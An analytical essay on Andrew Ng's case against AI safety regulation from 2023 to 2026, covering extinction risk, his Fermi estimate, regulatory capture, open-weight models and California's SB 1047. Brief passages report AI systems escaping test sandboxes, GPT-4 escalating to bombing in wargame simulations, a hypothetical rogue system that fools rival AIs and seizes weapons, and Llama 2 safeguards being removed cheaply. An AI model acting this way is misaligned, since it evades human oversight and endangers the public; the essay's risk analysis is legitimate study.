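# Andrew Ng's opposition to AI safety regulation since 2023

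## Ng's doubts about human extinction from AI, June to December 2023

Andrew Ng is a British-American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has taught machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data, to about eight million people online. In 2011 he founded Google Brain, a deep learning research project, and he later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, where he led an AI group of about 1,300 people. He co-founded the online course provider Coursera and still chairs it. According to his website, he also founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI skills, and is general partner of the venture capital firm AI Fund and an adjunct professor at Stanford University. Amazon appointed him to its board in April 2024. He has made much of his case about AI safety in his letters in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter.

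Since 2023 Ng has argued that fears of human extinction from AI are unfounded, that some large companies spread them to win rules that hurt competitors, and that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the models. The first claim is important because if AI had a real chance of killing everyone, there would be a case for regulating the models, whatever the motives of the people asking for it.

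Ng first addressed the question at length in response to a 22-word statement. On 30 May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in its *Statement on AI Risk*, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The third, Yann LeCun of Meta, had not signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short so that people who disagreed about the specific dangers, or about what to do, could still sign it. Because it was so short, it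 didn't explain how extinction would happen, and Ng criticized that omission.

### The letter of June 2023

That spring, an open letter had asked AI labs to stop work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Ng opposed the pause in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), where he put humanity losing control of AI among doomsayers' "unlikely scenarios." He replied to the extinction statement in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023), writing that he really respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction.

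Ng listed bias, unfairness, inaccurate outputs, job displacement and concentration of power as real risks of AI. He said he was more worried about jobs than the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay on the benefits of AI he otherwise recommended. He objected partly that stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, would take regulators' time away from privacy, transparency and antitrust.

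Ng also took from Andreessen the historical argument that new technologies set off moral panics that later pass. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever, that recorded sound harmed babies and that the car, "the devil wagon", would destroy the world. About ten years before the letter, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned of existential risk from AI, and Ng thought the new wave of warnings felt similar.

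Ng's examples of past alarms are fairly weak evidence. He drew them from the Pessimists Archive, a website that documents old fears of new technology, and a collection of alarms that look silly today will leave out warnings that proved right, such as the early ones about asbestos. No historical record could contain a correct prediction of human extinction either, since nobody would be left to write it down. The examples do show that public alarm alone is little evidence of danger. Ng himself noted one difference in 2023, that prominent scientists in the field shared the fear. He took that seriously, saying he had an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind and promising to talk to people who believed in the risk and report back.

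### The conversation with Hinton

Hinton was the most prominent of them. He had left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in June he and Ng recorded a conversation. Analytics India Magazine's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution* reports that they agreed AI researchers need a consensus like the one climate scientists reached on global warming. As long as experts contradict each other, anyone with an agenda can pick the expert who suits it, and policymakers can't get technical advice they can use.

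They also agreed that researchers should settle whether chatbots understand what they write. Hinton told Ng that some people believe they do, while others think they are "just stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together by statistical pattern without understanding them, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*. Both men sided with those who believe chatbots understand. Ng's favourite evidence was Othello-GPT, a variant of the GPT language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They found representations of the current position and the legal moves in the network's internal activations. Ng concluded that language models build models of the world.

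This matters for reading everything he wrote afterwards. Ng does not say that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. His argument runs nearly the other way: a system that understands people knows that they do not want to be wiped out. Hinton accepts the understanding and worries that such systems could escape human control anyway. So even a full consensus on whether models understand would have left the two apart, because their quarrel is over whether a system that knows what people want will act on it. (The six-month pause did not divide them, although Analytics India Magazine has Hinton supporting it. He called the idea "utterly unrealistic" that May, according to Daniel (2023), in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*.)

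The conversation did not settle how large the extinction risk is, and the hoped-for consensus has not emerged. Hinton and Ng still disagreed when they shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026, as Buntz (2026) describes in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*.

### "It could happen"

Ng reported back at Halloween, as he had promised, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* (2023), another letter in The Batch. He wrote that the people he had sought out worried that a malicious person might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species without noticing. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". Ng said he could not prove that AI won't drive humans to extinction, just as he could not prove that radio waves from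 Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out.

Ng is right that nobody could prove that AI, or anything else, is safe. But few policies rest on proof of safety or proof of harm. Regulators ask how likely a harm is and how much it would cost to make it less likely, and neither "I can't prove it won't happen" nor "it could happen" answers those questions. The comparison with aliens assumes the point at issue, since it only works if the reader already finds both dangers far-fetched. It is hard to judge how vague the arguments were, because Ng described each in about half a sentence and did not say who had made them.

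He had a second reason for discounting other people's fears, and he gave it to the US Senate in December. Ng's *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman: ask people about the chance of a tsunami in California, and images of tsunamis will push their answers up. People tend to overweight very unlikely events, so Ng was not surprised that even some AI scientists overestimate the risk of catastrophe. The trouble is that this bias explains an overestimate only once we know that the event is very unlikely. It cannot tell us whether this one is. For that one needs an estimate or some evidence, and by December Ng was offering a bit of both. (He was also charging that companies hype the fear for their own gain, which drew a public reply from Hinton, as VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* records.)

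### Trying to get GPT-4 to start a nuclear war

The evidence was a small experiment that Ng described in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023). GPT-4 lets developers supply functions, which are actions the model can request and other software then carries out. Ng supplied one that would supposedly trigger global thermonuclear war but was not connected to anything. He then told GPT-4 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and added that humans are their biggest cause. The experiment simulated a standard worry that an AI system will pursue a harmless goal by terrible means because nobody specified that those means were off limits.

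Ng tried many times with different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function. It chose other options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change. Ng concluded that today's models are "smart enough to know" that they should obey the law and avoid harm by default, and that the chance of a misaligned AI accidentally wiping out humanity while pursuing a badly specified goal seems "vanishingly small".

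The result counts against the crudest version of the worry, in which every capable system follows its instructions with perfect literalness. On that theory, GPT-4 might have treated a request about emissions as permission to kill, and it did not. The result does much less to show that the risk is "vanishingly small", partly for statistical reasons. If an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty attempts without a launch are compatible with a rate of 6%. Ng would have needed around 3,000 attempts to lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, and that limit would apply only to prompts of the kind he tried.

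The test was also easy to recognise. A function for starting a nuclear war is more obviously dangerous than a harmful plan made up of many ordinary-looking steps. Ng tested one model from 2023, and its refusals are weak evidence of how systems would behave if they could work alone for days or tell a test from real use.

Other researchers got very different behaviour from related models by changing the setting. *AI chatbots are worryingly enthusiastic about nuclear war* (Waite, 2024) reported on a study of military simulations in which GPT-4 resorted to bombing its opponents. Fanatical Futurist (2025) gives more detail on what appears to be the same study. The researchers told five models that they represented a country and put them through an invasion, a cyberattack and a peaceful scenario. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The most violent was GPT-4 Base, a version without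 the additional training that makes a model safe for the public, so it was not the model Ng had tested.

Citing the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Ng had said that public chatbots avoid accidental harm well because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. The gap between GPT-4 and its base version supports this claim, but it fits less well with his other claim, that models avoid harm because they are intelligent enough to recognise it. The base version had presumably learned much the same things about the world, including that people dislike nuclear war. If so, the additional training made the difference, and the remaining question is how reliably that training will work on more capable systems.

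### The Fermi estimate

In the Senate statement, Ng asked for a better method than citing authorities or averaging opinions. He proposed a Fermi estimate, which involves listing the steps that must occur for a catastrophe, guessing the probability of each, and multiplying the probabilities. He worked through an example in which an AI system takes over and causes human extinction within the next 100 years.

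1. One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity. Ng puts this below 1 in 1,000, because today's systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.
2. The other leading AI systems fail to identify it and to raise the alarm or stop it. He puts this below 1 in 100, given the growing ability of companies, universities and society to spot AI risks.
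3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating people who control them. Again he says below 1 in 100, because extinction would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable and the tools for that are well guarded.

The product is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million per century. At that rate, the expected wait for this kind of extinction would be about a billion years.

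Ng called the calculation hypothetical. He meant it to illustrate the method, admitted to "debatable assumptions" and said that a more rigorous study would do better, so it would be unfair to treat 1 in 10 million as his considered forecast. But he also said that, regardless of the details, he believed the risk of this scenario was vanishingly small, so it still matters how well the example supports that belief.

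The answer moves a great deal when the inputs do:

| Inputs | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's example | 1/1,000 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Each input ten times higher | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every step at 1 in 10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Rogue system at 1 in 10, then even odds | 1/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 in 40 |

The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one row over another. Hinton has given a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. Ng's three steps would multiply to 20% if each had a probability of nearly 60%. Hinton's figure covers a wider class of outcomes than extinction, and he warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Ng's three probabilities are also guesses, although splitting one guess into three has the advantage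 of making it easier to criticise.

Uncertainty about the inputs also raises the estimate. Someone who is 90% confident that Ng's figures are right, and gives the remaining 10% to the row where every step is 1 in 10, would reach an overall estimate of 0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times Ng's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that he is wrong. An estimate of 1 in 10 million requires being extremely sure of the inputs, and Ng's own caveats suggest that he was not.

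Then there is the time span. Ng supports the first step with the good behaviour of today's systems, while the estimate covers a century of future ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 were the chance for each new top system, and five companies each released one a year. That makes 500 systems in 100 years, and the chance that at least one goes rogue would be about 39%. With Ng's other two steps unchanged, the total rises to roughly 1 in 25,000. (By August 2026 Hinton was citing AI systems that had escaped the sandboxes, or closed test environments, of leading companies, as Buntz reports. This is a long way from a wish to destroy humanity, but it does bear on how safely one can extrapolate from 2023.)

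Another difficulty is that the three probabilities cannot simply be multiplied if they were estimated separately. The rule for three events A, B and C is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), so the second number should be the chance that the other systems fail *in a world where one has already gone rogue*. Ng's reasons for his 1 in 100 concern the world in general. Yet leading companies train their models in similar ways on similar data, and a flaw that turned one system against people might also be present in the others. If there is an even chance that the cause is a shared flaw, and the other systems fail half the time in that case, the second probability rises from 1% to about 25%, and the total from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 400,000. The third probability could rise as well, since a system able to fool its rivals is probably better than average at getting hold of weapons. Dependence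 can also reduce the risk, because a few small, frightening failures might put everyone on guard and make the later steps less likely.

Finally, the calculation covers only one path to extinction. Ng noted that he had assumed the rogue would be one of the top systems, and he listed bioweapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks as separate dangers. The calculation also omits the inadvertent extinction that his own interviewees described in the autumn, in which no system adopts the goal of killing anyone. The total risk is at least as large as the risk along any single path, so a low figure for one path doesn't limit the total. The total could still be small, since ten paths at 1 in 10 million each would add up to no more than 1 in a million. Ng's critics need one path with a much higher probability than his, and his challenge to them to spell it out step by step is fair. His third step is also the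 hardest of the three to dispute, because killing every last human is far more difficult than causing a disaster. That difficulty makes extinction in the strict sense less likely, but it is much less reassuring about the broader catastrophes in Hinton's 20%.

Ng asked the Senate to take the exercise further by funding the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy and other agencies to develop realistic scenarios and estimate how likely they are.

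### Bioweapons

Ng thought the doomsday risk most worth studying was deliberate misuse, especially a terrorist or hostile state using AI to make a bioweapon. He still doubted that AI would help much. He told the senators that you can get instructions from ChatGPT for winning an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would stay hard even with AI.

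In the December letter he explained this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole job speeds up when one part does. If AI takes over a step that makes up 10% of the effort, at least 90% remains, so the attacker works at most 1.11 times as fast. This result depends on the 10% figure, which Ng gave only as an example. At 50% the limit would be a factor of two, and at 90% a factor of ten. The law also applies only to effort, but a would-be attacker may be stopped by a single step that they cannot do at all. Ng allowed for this possibility. If AI exposed procedures that were not publicly known, he saw a case for keeping such material out of training data, and he favoured stricter customer screening by companies that manufacture organisms.

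Later evidence is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks, much as Ng would have predicted. Developers have meanwhile become more cautious about newer models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as reaching its lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that its later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel ones. These are the company's judgements about its own models, and they do not measure what a novice can do in a laboratory.

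## The charge of regulatory capture and the case for regulating applications, late 2023

Ng believed the danger of extinction was negligible, and in an interview published by The Australian Financial Review on 30 October 2023 he offered another explanation for why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a warning about it. Some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source", he said, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he described two bad ideas, that AI could make humans extinct and that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements on it. Together, he said, they produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which would "crush innovation".

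Ng usually uses "open source" to mean open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly, the term also covers code and sometimes training data. Meta's Llama 2 was a prominent open-weight model in 2023. Free models like it compete with the closed models that companies such as OpenAI charge people to use.

Much of the argument that followed was about the word "lying", which does not appear in Ng's quoted remarks. The newspaper used it in its headline, which survives as the title of Best of AI's *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger* (2023), a summary of the interview. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) has a milder headline but uses "lying" in the summary beneath it. "Creating fear" is also a serious accusation, but people can create fear by talking constantly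 about a danger they believe in. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared most of Ng's views on this, wrote that "lying is a big word that I haven't used", according to VentureBeat. He thought some of the tech leaders were genuinely worried but mistaken.

According to Best of AI, Ng preferred thoughtful regulation to none, but thought no regulation might be better than what many countries were heading towards.

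### How fear could close a market

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation by an industry or company so that it serves that company's interests, for example by burdening rivals. Ng's version of it, put together from the interview, his Halloween letter and his December statement to the Senate, goes roughly like this:

1. Large AI companies tell politicians and the public that AI might end humanity.
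2. Politicians respond by requiring licences for large models, or extensive reporting.
3. Compliance costs a newcomer nearly as much as an established company, so it hurts the newcomer more. Open projects may be unable to comply at all.
4. Fewer rivals appear, and the established companies keep the market.

In the Senate statement Ng called this an attempt to "pull up the ladder". Suppose a licence requires $1 million of legal work, testing and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for a start-up that earns $2 million. An open project may earn nothing from its model, and it can't promise a regulator how others will use the weights it has released. Exempting small developers would help them directly, but many start-ups build on open models trained by large companies, and the exemption would not protect those models.

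Many speakers at a Senate hearing in 2023 suggested licensing, according to The Verge, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, distrusted the idea for nearly the opposite reason to Ng's. She expected a "superficial checkbox exercise" that would let companies say they were licensed and carry on without real liability. She and Ng could both be right about the same licence if companies with compliance departments could get it easily and others could not.

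The charge of regulatory capture doesn't require anybody to be insincere, since people with moral concerns and businesses that stand to profit can support the same rules. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South on moral grounds and the bootleggers who gained customers when legal sales stopped. LeCun described the AI debate similarly when he told Geoffrey Hinton that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports the exchange, along with a harsher view from Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal. She called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was using to promote its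 products.

Ng's criticism extended beyond companies. In the Halloween letter, which opened The Batch's *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices* issue, he wrote that individuals can turn attention into speaking fees, that non-profits can raise money to fight "phantoms that they've conjured", and that legislators can attract campaign contributions by acting tough on tech companies. He also wrote that he didn't doubt the sincerity of many people who worry, and he told the Senate much the same. These incentives exist, but they would exist whether or not the danger was real, just as charities that fight malaria raise money by describing a real disease.

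### Hinton, Musk and the chief executives

Hinton replied on X the day after the interview appeared. He wrote that Ng was claiming that the idea of extinction was "a big-tech conspiracy", which did not fit with Hinton having left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. He had no quarrel with the company, which he said on resigning had "acted very responsibly", as DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports. He had also invested in a company on the other side of the debate, Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Fortune (2023) that talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was harming practical policy work. In the week before the interview, Hinton, Bengio and 22 co-authors had called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a request that seems unlikely to have been made on behalf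 of the biggest spenders.

Hinton's example shows that company interests do not explain all of the fear. But Ng's quoted words were only about certain large companies, and a company can exploit a fear that others hold honestly. His remark about sincerity in the letter that week is a fair answer to Hinton.

The word "creating" is harder to defend. Ng himself had pointed out in June that such warnings were about ten years old. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That was most of a year before OpenAI's formal founding, when he had no models to protect from open rivals. At most the companies took up an old fear and made use of it. (The quarrel seems to have stayed friendly. Ng posted a photo of himself at the party for Hinton's retirement from Google.)

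Musk also replied, saying the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If rules applied only to such clusters, the cost to small companies would be indirect. Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, that year, so he too had a stake in the outcome.

Most chief executives of the largest technology companies played down the fear of extinction, though one would expect them to spread it if it served their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that rivals people in every area. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos, then running Amazon, had called them overhyped in 2018. The warnings came mostly from the heads of specialised labs.

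Ng's charge fits the labs better than the tech giants, because the labs sold access to closed models and free alternatives threatened that business. But the two groups are hard to separate. Google owns DeepMind, Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement. If a defender of Ng replied that the giants had no need to warn anyone because their partners were doing it, then both warnings and reassurance would count as evidence of the same plan, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

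Ng was still making the accusation in August 2026, when he said on stage in Las Vegas that leading labs were using fear to "drive laws that crack down on open-weight models". According to Buntz, Hinton replied that every industry would prefer to escape regulation, and that this one had spent a lot persuading people that regulation is like a car's brakes, when he thought it was more like the steering wheel.

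### What an interest proves

A speaker's interest in a claim does not determine whether the claim is true, but it does affect how much we learn from hearing the speaker make it.

Suppose an AI company would warn of extinction with 90% probability if the danger were real, and also with 90% probability if it were not, because warnings are good for business. Its warning is then no evidence either way, and someone who put the danger at 1 in 100 beforehand should still put it at 1 in 100 afterwards. If the company would warn only 30% of the time when there was no danger, the warning should triple the odds and raise the estimate to about 3 in 100. So the capture argument, even if it succeeds completely, only gives a reason to disregard the companies' warnings. Ng needed his other arguments, such as the Fermi estimate he gave the Senate, to lower the estimate below what it was before the companies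 spoke.

Ng had interests of his own. His firm AI Fund builds new AI companies, according to the introduction to his Stanford talk *The Near Future of AI* (2023), and start-ups that make products out of other people's models benefit when good models are free. He disclosed that his example of the harm done by extinction talk, high school students who had grown apprehensive about AI, came from courses designed by Kira Learning, an AI Fund company. DeepLearning.AI also does better if students aren't frightened away.

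Ng joined Amazon's board only after making his 2023 statements, so the seat can't explain them. It also ties him to a major investor in Anthropic, one of the labs whose warnings he distrusts.

Ng's policy proposals suited him reasonably well as a start-up investor, since they would leave models unregulated and put the heaviest duties on products with huge audiences. But AI Fund's companies make applications, which he wanted governments to regulate. If Altman's financial interests are a reason to discount his word, so are Ng's, but the arguments of both still have to be judged.

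### Blenders and electric cars

In his statement to the Senate, Ng proposed regulating applications instead. He compared AI to Nikola Tesla's alternating-current electric motor. The motor is a technology, and a blender or electric car that uses it is an application. Motors have so many uses that it is hard to say in general what a safe one would be, while the benefits and dangers of blenders are easy to list. In AI, a model that engineers are still testing in a company's data centre is technology, which Ng called "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when somebody uses it to build software for medical diagnosis.

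Regulators can then start from the results they want, requiring medical devices to be safe, lending software not to discriminate and self-driving cars not to hit people. This is practical because agencies that already know about medicine or lending can do much of the work, and they can judge a product against the job it is supposed to do.

Ng also wanted products with more users to face more requirements. He proposed tiers like those of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which asks more of large employers than of small ones. A chat service with 100 million users can spread far more misinformation than a research project with 100 users, and its owner is more likely to be able to afford compliance. The requirements would also depend on the use, since a medical device carries a life-or-death risk.

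Ng proposed compulsory transparency for the largest platforms. The public had learned about the harms of social media through whistleblowers, journalists, academic studies and luck, and he thought similar problems were probably hidden in AI products. His example was simulated girlfriends and boyfriends, which might manipulate people into falling in love and profit from it. Companies can miss such problems themselves. For years YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people watching, and its employees were not broadly aware that this amplified hateful content. A bill then before Congress, PATA, would have opened social media companies to outside scrutiny. Ng wanted to extend it to any company that delivers content to a large audience, with access for government agencies, academics and journalists. The funding he requested for risk estimates was meant to let agencies hire AI engineers, who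 are expensive.

Ng's proposals are more substantial than the label "opponent of AI safety regulation" suggests. Some of them, such as giving outsiders access, could bother large companies more than a licensing requirement would.

### The horsepower objection

On the day the interview appeared, President Biden signed an executive order that set a compute threshold. Developers had to tell the government about their safety tests and security for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Ng told the Senate that this made as much sense as regulating high-horsepower motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could go into a dangerous medical device or power machinery in a bioweapons lab. Likewise, he argued, both small and large models can give bad medical advice or generate disinformation.

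He is right that computation is a poor measure of risk. Even the White House seems to have partly agreed, because its order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But a threshold can still be useful if it helps to decide which models deserve a closer look. Governments use engine power this way. The European Union's entry-level motorcycle licence stops at 11 kilowatts, about 15 horsepower, although a careful rider on a powerful motorcycle may be safer than a reckless one on a small one. Ng could reply that the licence regulates the use of a finished motorcycle, not the motor inside it. That reply works for AI only if most of the danger arises after someone has turned the model into a product.

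The threshold also matters for the capture argument because it determines which companies the rule covers. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. At $2 an hour, that comes to nearly $140 million, which puts Musk's garage start-up well outside the rule. But if the price of computation halved every two years, the same training run would cost about $35 million after four years and $4 million after ten. Unless somebody kept raising the threshold, a rule written for the largest companies would eventually cover fairly ordinary ones.

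### Dangers that come before any use

The main objection to regulating only applications is that some dangers come from a model's general abilities, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Unlike a motor, a language model picks up many abilities from its training data that its designers didn't plan. Ng himself said in Las Vegas that training on the public internet makes models potentially good at everything from school exams to cyberattacks. A company may sell such a model as a writing assistant and comply with every rule for writing assistants, while a customer uses it to hack into a bank. Requiring approval for applications would not stop that customer, who is already breaking the law and would not seek approval.

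A system can also cause trouble during testing, as in Hinton's examples of AI systems escaping their test environments. If this happens before release, the system still counts as technology under Ng's definition, so a law about applications would not yet apply to it.

Sorting products by reach has a similar problem. Reach is a good guide to harms that add up user by user, such as misinformation, but it can miss rare catastrophes. If a product does an average of $1 of harm to each of 100 million users, the total is $100 million. A tool with 100 users does the same expected harm if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them uses it to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. Ng's tiers would put the small tool in the lightest category unless regulators already knew what it could do, and they would have to test the model to find out.

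Ng had a partial answer for bioweapons. He expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cures quickly and cheaply before a poor terrorist group could make a capable weapon. This is reasonable, but drugs need years of trials that weapons don't, so the warning might come late. Regulators could look for it earlier, in the laboratory, but they would then be assessing the technology rather than its applications.

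### Weights that nobody can recall

Ng most wanted to protect open models. In November he spoke in San Francisco at meetings of the World Economic Forum and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter in The Batch, summarised his message that governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle it with regulation. He praised the European Union's AI Act for dealing thoughtfully with applications, such as software that sorts job applicants or predicts crime. But he objected to its reporting requirements for companies that develop foundation models, the general models on which others build, and sided with France and Germany, which had just held up the act over those requirements.

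Ng's letter also describes motives that have little to do with capture. One faction in the United States wanted to slow the release of open models so that adversaries could not use them for military or economic advantage. Ng said he would also hate to see open source used in unjust wars, but thought slowing AI down would sacrifice too much. He found that few senior US officials took extinction seriously (the subject "tends to lead to eye-rolls"), though they did worry about disinformation. He argued that most other countries would benefit from openness, because the United States had so much of the talent and technology that barriers would leave them further behind.

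Ng showed a Financial Times reporter a model from the French company Mistral running on his laptop with the WiFi off, according to OODA Loop's *Andrew Ng*. Someone who runs a model this way doesn't have to send private data to anyone, and no company can raise the price or withdraw the service. Outsiders can also study the model's weights directly.

The main objection is that nobody can recall weights once they are public. If OpenAI discovers that customers are misusing a closed model, it can block them, retrain the model or switch it off. After an open release, the developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Users can also remove the safeguards, which reportedly cost about $200 for Llama 2 in 2023. The altered model would then help with recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Critics pointed out that the relevant papers were already public. They were right to raise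 this, because the risk from releasing a model is only what it adds to the papers, search engines and other models that people already have. That added risk may have been very small for Llama 2 but could be much larger for a stronger model.

In his letter, Ng does not address the problem of recall. He argues that the benefits of a general-purpose technology like electricity far outweigh its harms. That may well be true of open models as a whole but false of a particular one. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who shared the stage with Ng and Hinton in 2026, rejected the choice between open and closed and pointed to nuclear physics, where scientists generally publish their results while governments tightly control uranium. Model weights are hard to place in her comparison because people can copy them as easily as a paper and use them as directly as uranium.

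A developer who is unsure about a model can offer it through a controlled service first and release the weights later, but can't take the weights back once they are released. Ng would see the delay as a real loss to everyone who could have built on the model in the meantime. Whether the delay is justified depends on what the model can do, and someone has to find that out before the release, when the model is still what Ng calls technology rather than an application.

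## The campaign against California's SB 1047, 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. The bill applied to models regardless of how people used them, an approach Ng had advised the US Senate against two months earlier. He campaigned against the bill all summer. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the sister organisation of the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored it.

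### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, covered a model if training it used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the main threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model, so the bill would have covered no model then on the market.

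The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same toll from an AI system that acts with little supervision and does what would be a serious crime if a human did it; and other harms of comparable severity. Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million was for the death of everyone, so it has little bearing on a bill that also covered $500 million of damage. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, carried out without a language model, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

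Developers of covered models would have had to:

- secure the model against theft before training it, publish a safety and security protocol (with redactions), and be able to shut down every copy under their control;
- test before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
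- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported a dangerous model to the state. The attorney general could sue for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, or 30% for later violations. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

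### "Blenders Versus Bombs"

Ng published *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) in The Batch on 5 June, two weeks after the state Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill. He said the bill had many faults but concentrated on its definition of a "hazardous capability", which was then roughly a model's capacity to help someone cause one of the listed harms. Ng argued that this could make developers liable for what other people did with their models. Because no developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, he expected the bill to stifle developers, especially those who release open models. He returned to his comparison with electric motors, imagining a law that would make the manufacturer liable "if anyone uses a motor in a harmful way". He argued that manufacturers would then close or make motors too small to be useful.

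That hypothetical law is much harsher than the bill. The version dated the same day as Ng's letter called for "reasonable assurance" from developers and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. It also counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model.

Ng still had a point about modified models. The same version of the bill treated a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had altered the model. The Assembly committee backed the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", but it had a similar concern, doubting that a developer could vouch for a model across the wide range of alterations for which it would be responsible. The original developer stayed responsible for altered copies until somebody had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest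 covered model. Yet OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The committee's remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027.

The committee removed the term "hazardous capability" that month, mainly to simplify the wording. Under the final text, developers who failed to take reasonable care could still be liable for harm done by others if their models "materially enabled" it. No amendment addressed Ng's underlying objection to regulating models at all.

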